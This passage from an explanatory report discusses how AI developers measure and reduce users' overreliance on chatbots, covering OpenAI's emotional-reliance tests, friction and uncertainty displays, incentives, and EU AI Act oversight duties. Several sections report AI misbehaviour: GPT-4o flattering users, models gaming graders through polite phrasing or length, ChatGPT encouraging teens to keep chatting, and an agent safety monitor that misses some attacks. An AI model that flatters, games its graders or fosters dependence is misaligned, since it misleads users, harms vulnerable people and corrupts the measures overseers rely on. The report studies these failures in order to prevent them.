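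OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It could have asked the same people a week later whether they still agreed with the advice and whether they regretted acting on it. It could also have run a simpler test by presenting the model with users who were plainly wrong and counting how often it agreed with them.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good, to add sycophancy tests to its review, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. One episode doesn't show how far to trust those impressions, because nobody has published how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. OpenAI also didn't count the users who acted on the flattery, so the amount of overreliance it caused is unknown.

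### Testing for emotional reliance before release

At the time of the withdrawal, OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but didn't test for it before releasing a model. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add such tests to its standard safety checks for future models, and it did so for GPT-5.1, according to that model's card. The tests check whether a model's replies encourage unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it.

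The first test soon had little room left to show improvement. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the October 2025 model already scored 0.976 out of 1. OpenAI has since added conversations with simulated users, who respond to what the model writes and try to draw out bad replies. In August 2026, OpenAI reported these shares of acceptable messages:

| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant (June update) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
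|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |

Only the decline on self-harm was statistically significant. The change for emotional reliance would matter if it were real, because small rates per message add up over a long conversation. If the model sends 20 messages in each conversation, and each message has an independent 1.1% chance of breaking the rules, about 20% of conversations will contain at least one bad message. With a 3.9% chance, about 55% will. Bad messages probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make both figures lower.

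When OpenAI tested the new model with real users, however, it saw no increase in undesirable replies on any of the three subjects. It released the model and committed to investigating why the live and simulated results differed. The simulated users may have been too extreme to predict ordinary behaviour, but a live test can also miss a real decline when the relevant conversations are rare.

For example, OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.03% of messages showed potentially heightened attachment, which would be 300 messages in a trial with a million. If the share of those messages that got bad replies rose from 1.1% to 3.9%, the number of bad replies would rise from about 3 to 12, and a grader's false alarms could easily hide the difference.

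OpenAI still uses these tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of tests for users under 18, including emotional reliance. It also states that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. Two October cards, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), again include simulated-user tests on mental health.

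All of these tests grade the model's replies. OpenAI also estimated that its October 2025 update cut undesirable replies about emotional reliance by around 80% in live traffic, which is better evidence than a simulation. But it has not reported whether fewer people became emotionally reliant, and someone could grow attached to an assistant even if it always recommends seeing friends.

Outside testers have also found differences between the model's scores and how the product behaves. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers in August 2026. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay in the tests. But when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen linked accounts, the parents' accounts received no alerts. The testers were not real teenagers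 and the accounts were new, so the results don't measure how often the alerts fail in ordinary use, but they do show that a developer has to test the whole product as well as the model.

### Friction, sources, uncertainty and breaks

Developers can also change how the product presents its output. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend extra clicks or disclaimers at critical moments, clearer expressions of uncertainty, and teaching users what the models can't do. The evidence for most of these comes from experiments:

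| Response | Laboratory evidence | Evidence from live products |
|---|---|---|
| Friction, such as an extra click | It can reduce reliance | Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts |
| Prompts to check sources | Researchers have tracked clicks on sources | No published effect on the catch rate |
| Uncertainty displays | They can change how much people rely on AI | No published effect on the catch rate |
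| Break reminders | None reported | OpenAI uses them but has reported no effect |

Claude Code's permission prompts amount to a large trial of friction, although without a comparison group. They suggest that friction becomes less effective when it appears at every step, so a product should reserve it for risky actions.

Friction can also reduce reliance on good output. Suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs are right, and an extra click makes users 10 percentage points less likely to accept any output, right or wrong. They will reject 10 more errors and 90 more correct outputs. The extra click is worthwhile only if accepting an error does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct output.

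To run a live test of a prompt that tells users to check sources, a company would have to count how many wrong answers users correct with and without the prompt. Counting clicks on sources isn't enough, because a user can open a source without noticing that it contradicts the answer.

Uncertainty displays have more potential because they can show people which outputs to check. Suppose an assistant errs in 20 of 1,000 outputs and marks 200 as uncertain, including 16 of the 20 errors. The error rate is then 8% among the marked outputs and 0.5% among the rest. At the break-even rate of 1.25% from the earlier example, users should check the marked outputs and skip the others, which saves 800 checks and still covers most of the errors. If the assistant marks outputs at random, both groups have a 2% error rate, so the display doesn't help users choose which outputs to check.

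Making the marks accurate is difficult. Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models can't yet express their uncertainty reliably, and that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones whether or not they are correct. An honest display could therefore score poorly in an A/B test based on ratings, for the same reason that the flattering version of GPT-4o scored well.

OpenAI added break reminders for long sessions in 2025, and its 2026 cards describe similar prompts for teenagers. OpenAI could test these reminders by showing them to a random half of eligible users. Total weekly use, sleep and time with other people would be more informative outcomes than session length, since people can close one chat and open another. A reminder may achieve little if the chatbot's replies encourage users to send another message. Maxwell (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens’ Safety Guardrails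 Fail to Flag Crises or Limit Engagement*, reports that the teenage version of ChatGPT still encourages young people to keep chatting.

### When the measure becomes the target

A measure often stops tracking overreliance once a team has to improve the score. Suppose a company plants equal numbers of obvious and subtle errors, and users catch 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, for an overall catch rate of 50%. If the team responsible for that rate makes 90% of the planted errors obvious, it rises to 74%, although users haven't become more careful.

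Models can also learn to satisfy a grader without improving, for example by using polite phrases like those that changed the grades for disempowerment. Similarly, longer answers can earn higher scores on OpenAI's health benchmark without being more useful, so OpenAI now deducts points for length.

It helps to keep the final test hidden from the people who improve the product. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode's check against simulated attacks, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The check caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. A company could likewise have outsiders keep a set of planted errors hidden from its developers. It should also report the original measure beside a different one, such as the resulting harm, because gaming both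 at once is harder.

### Revenue and outside access

Reducing overreliance can cost a company money. City AM's *ChatGPT*, a commentary on OpenAI's 2025 safety changes, describes the company as balancing user safety against engagement and pressure to earn revenue. A company's incentive to encourage heavy use depends on how it makes money. Under a flat subscription, heavy use raises costs but may keep people subscribing, while usage fees and advertising bring in more money as use increases.

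A/B tests can bring this conflict into ordinary decisions, because OpenAI examines patterns of use among their results. Suppose 0.15% of users are emotionally reliant and use the product ten times as much as everyone else. A change that halves the reliant users' use will lower total use by about 0.7%. A team that treats use as a sign of quality will record that drop as a loss, even though the change worked as intended.

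A change can also serve both safety and a company's commercial interests. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests, and it presents the mode as both safer and more productive. Both claims may be true, although these users chose the mode and may have been more productive anyway. But a company has less reason to look for flaws in a safety result that also helps its sales.

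That is the best argument for giving outsiders access to data. To interpret the comparison of flagged sessions, they would mainly need the total number of sessions in each mode and the number flagged. For the tester experiment, they would need the missing figures on harmless commands. These totals don't identify anyone, so outsiders don't always need access to private conversations.

Other questions require developers to cooperate more closely with outside researchers. Transluce, a research organization, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in a mental health crisis and 77 versions of AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic made the simulations more realistic by supplying anonymized information about how people use their chatbots for support. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to study how their consumer apps differ from the programming interfaces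 that outsiders usually test. Such access lets outsiders check the chatbots' replies, but to study dependence they would also need information about users over time.

Public tests help less with that problem. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open benchmark for comparing models, which OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. Like OpenAI's own tests before release, the benchmark evaluates responses rather than what happens to the people who receive them.

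### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will require some developers to consider automation bias. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias.

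Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, which are those used for listed purposes, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products. A system that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk. A general chatbot or coding agent does not become high-risk just because people overrely on it. Article 14 places the design duties on the provider, while Article 26 requires organizations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

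Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and specifies no method for measuring automation bias. But the Act does require oversight to be effective, and a provider can't show that with a warning in the manual, even if the warning makes people aware of the bias. If a provider planted errors in a test of its recruitment tool and found that reviewers caught 14% of them, it would struggle to defend human review as an effective safeguard.

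The duties will start on December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes and on August 2, 2028 for regulated products. They were originally due to start on August 2, 2026 and August 2, 2027, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed both dates, as The National Law Review reported that month.
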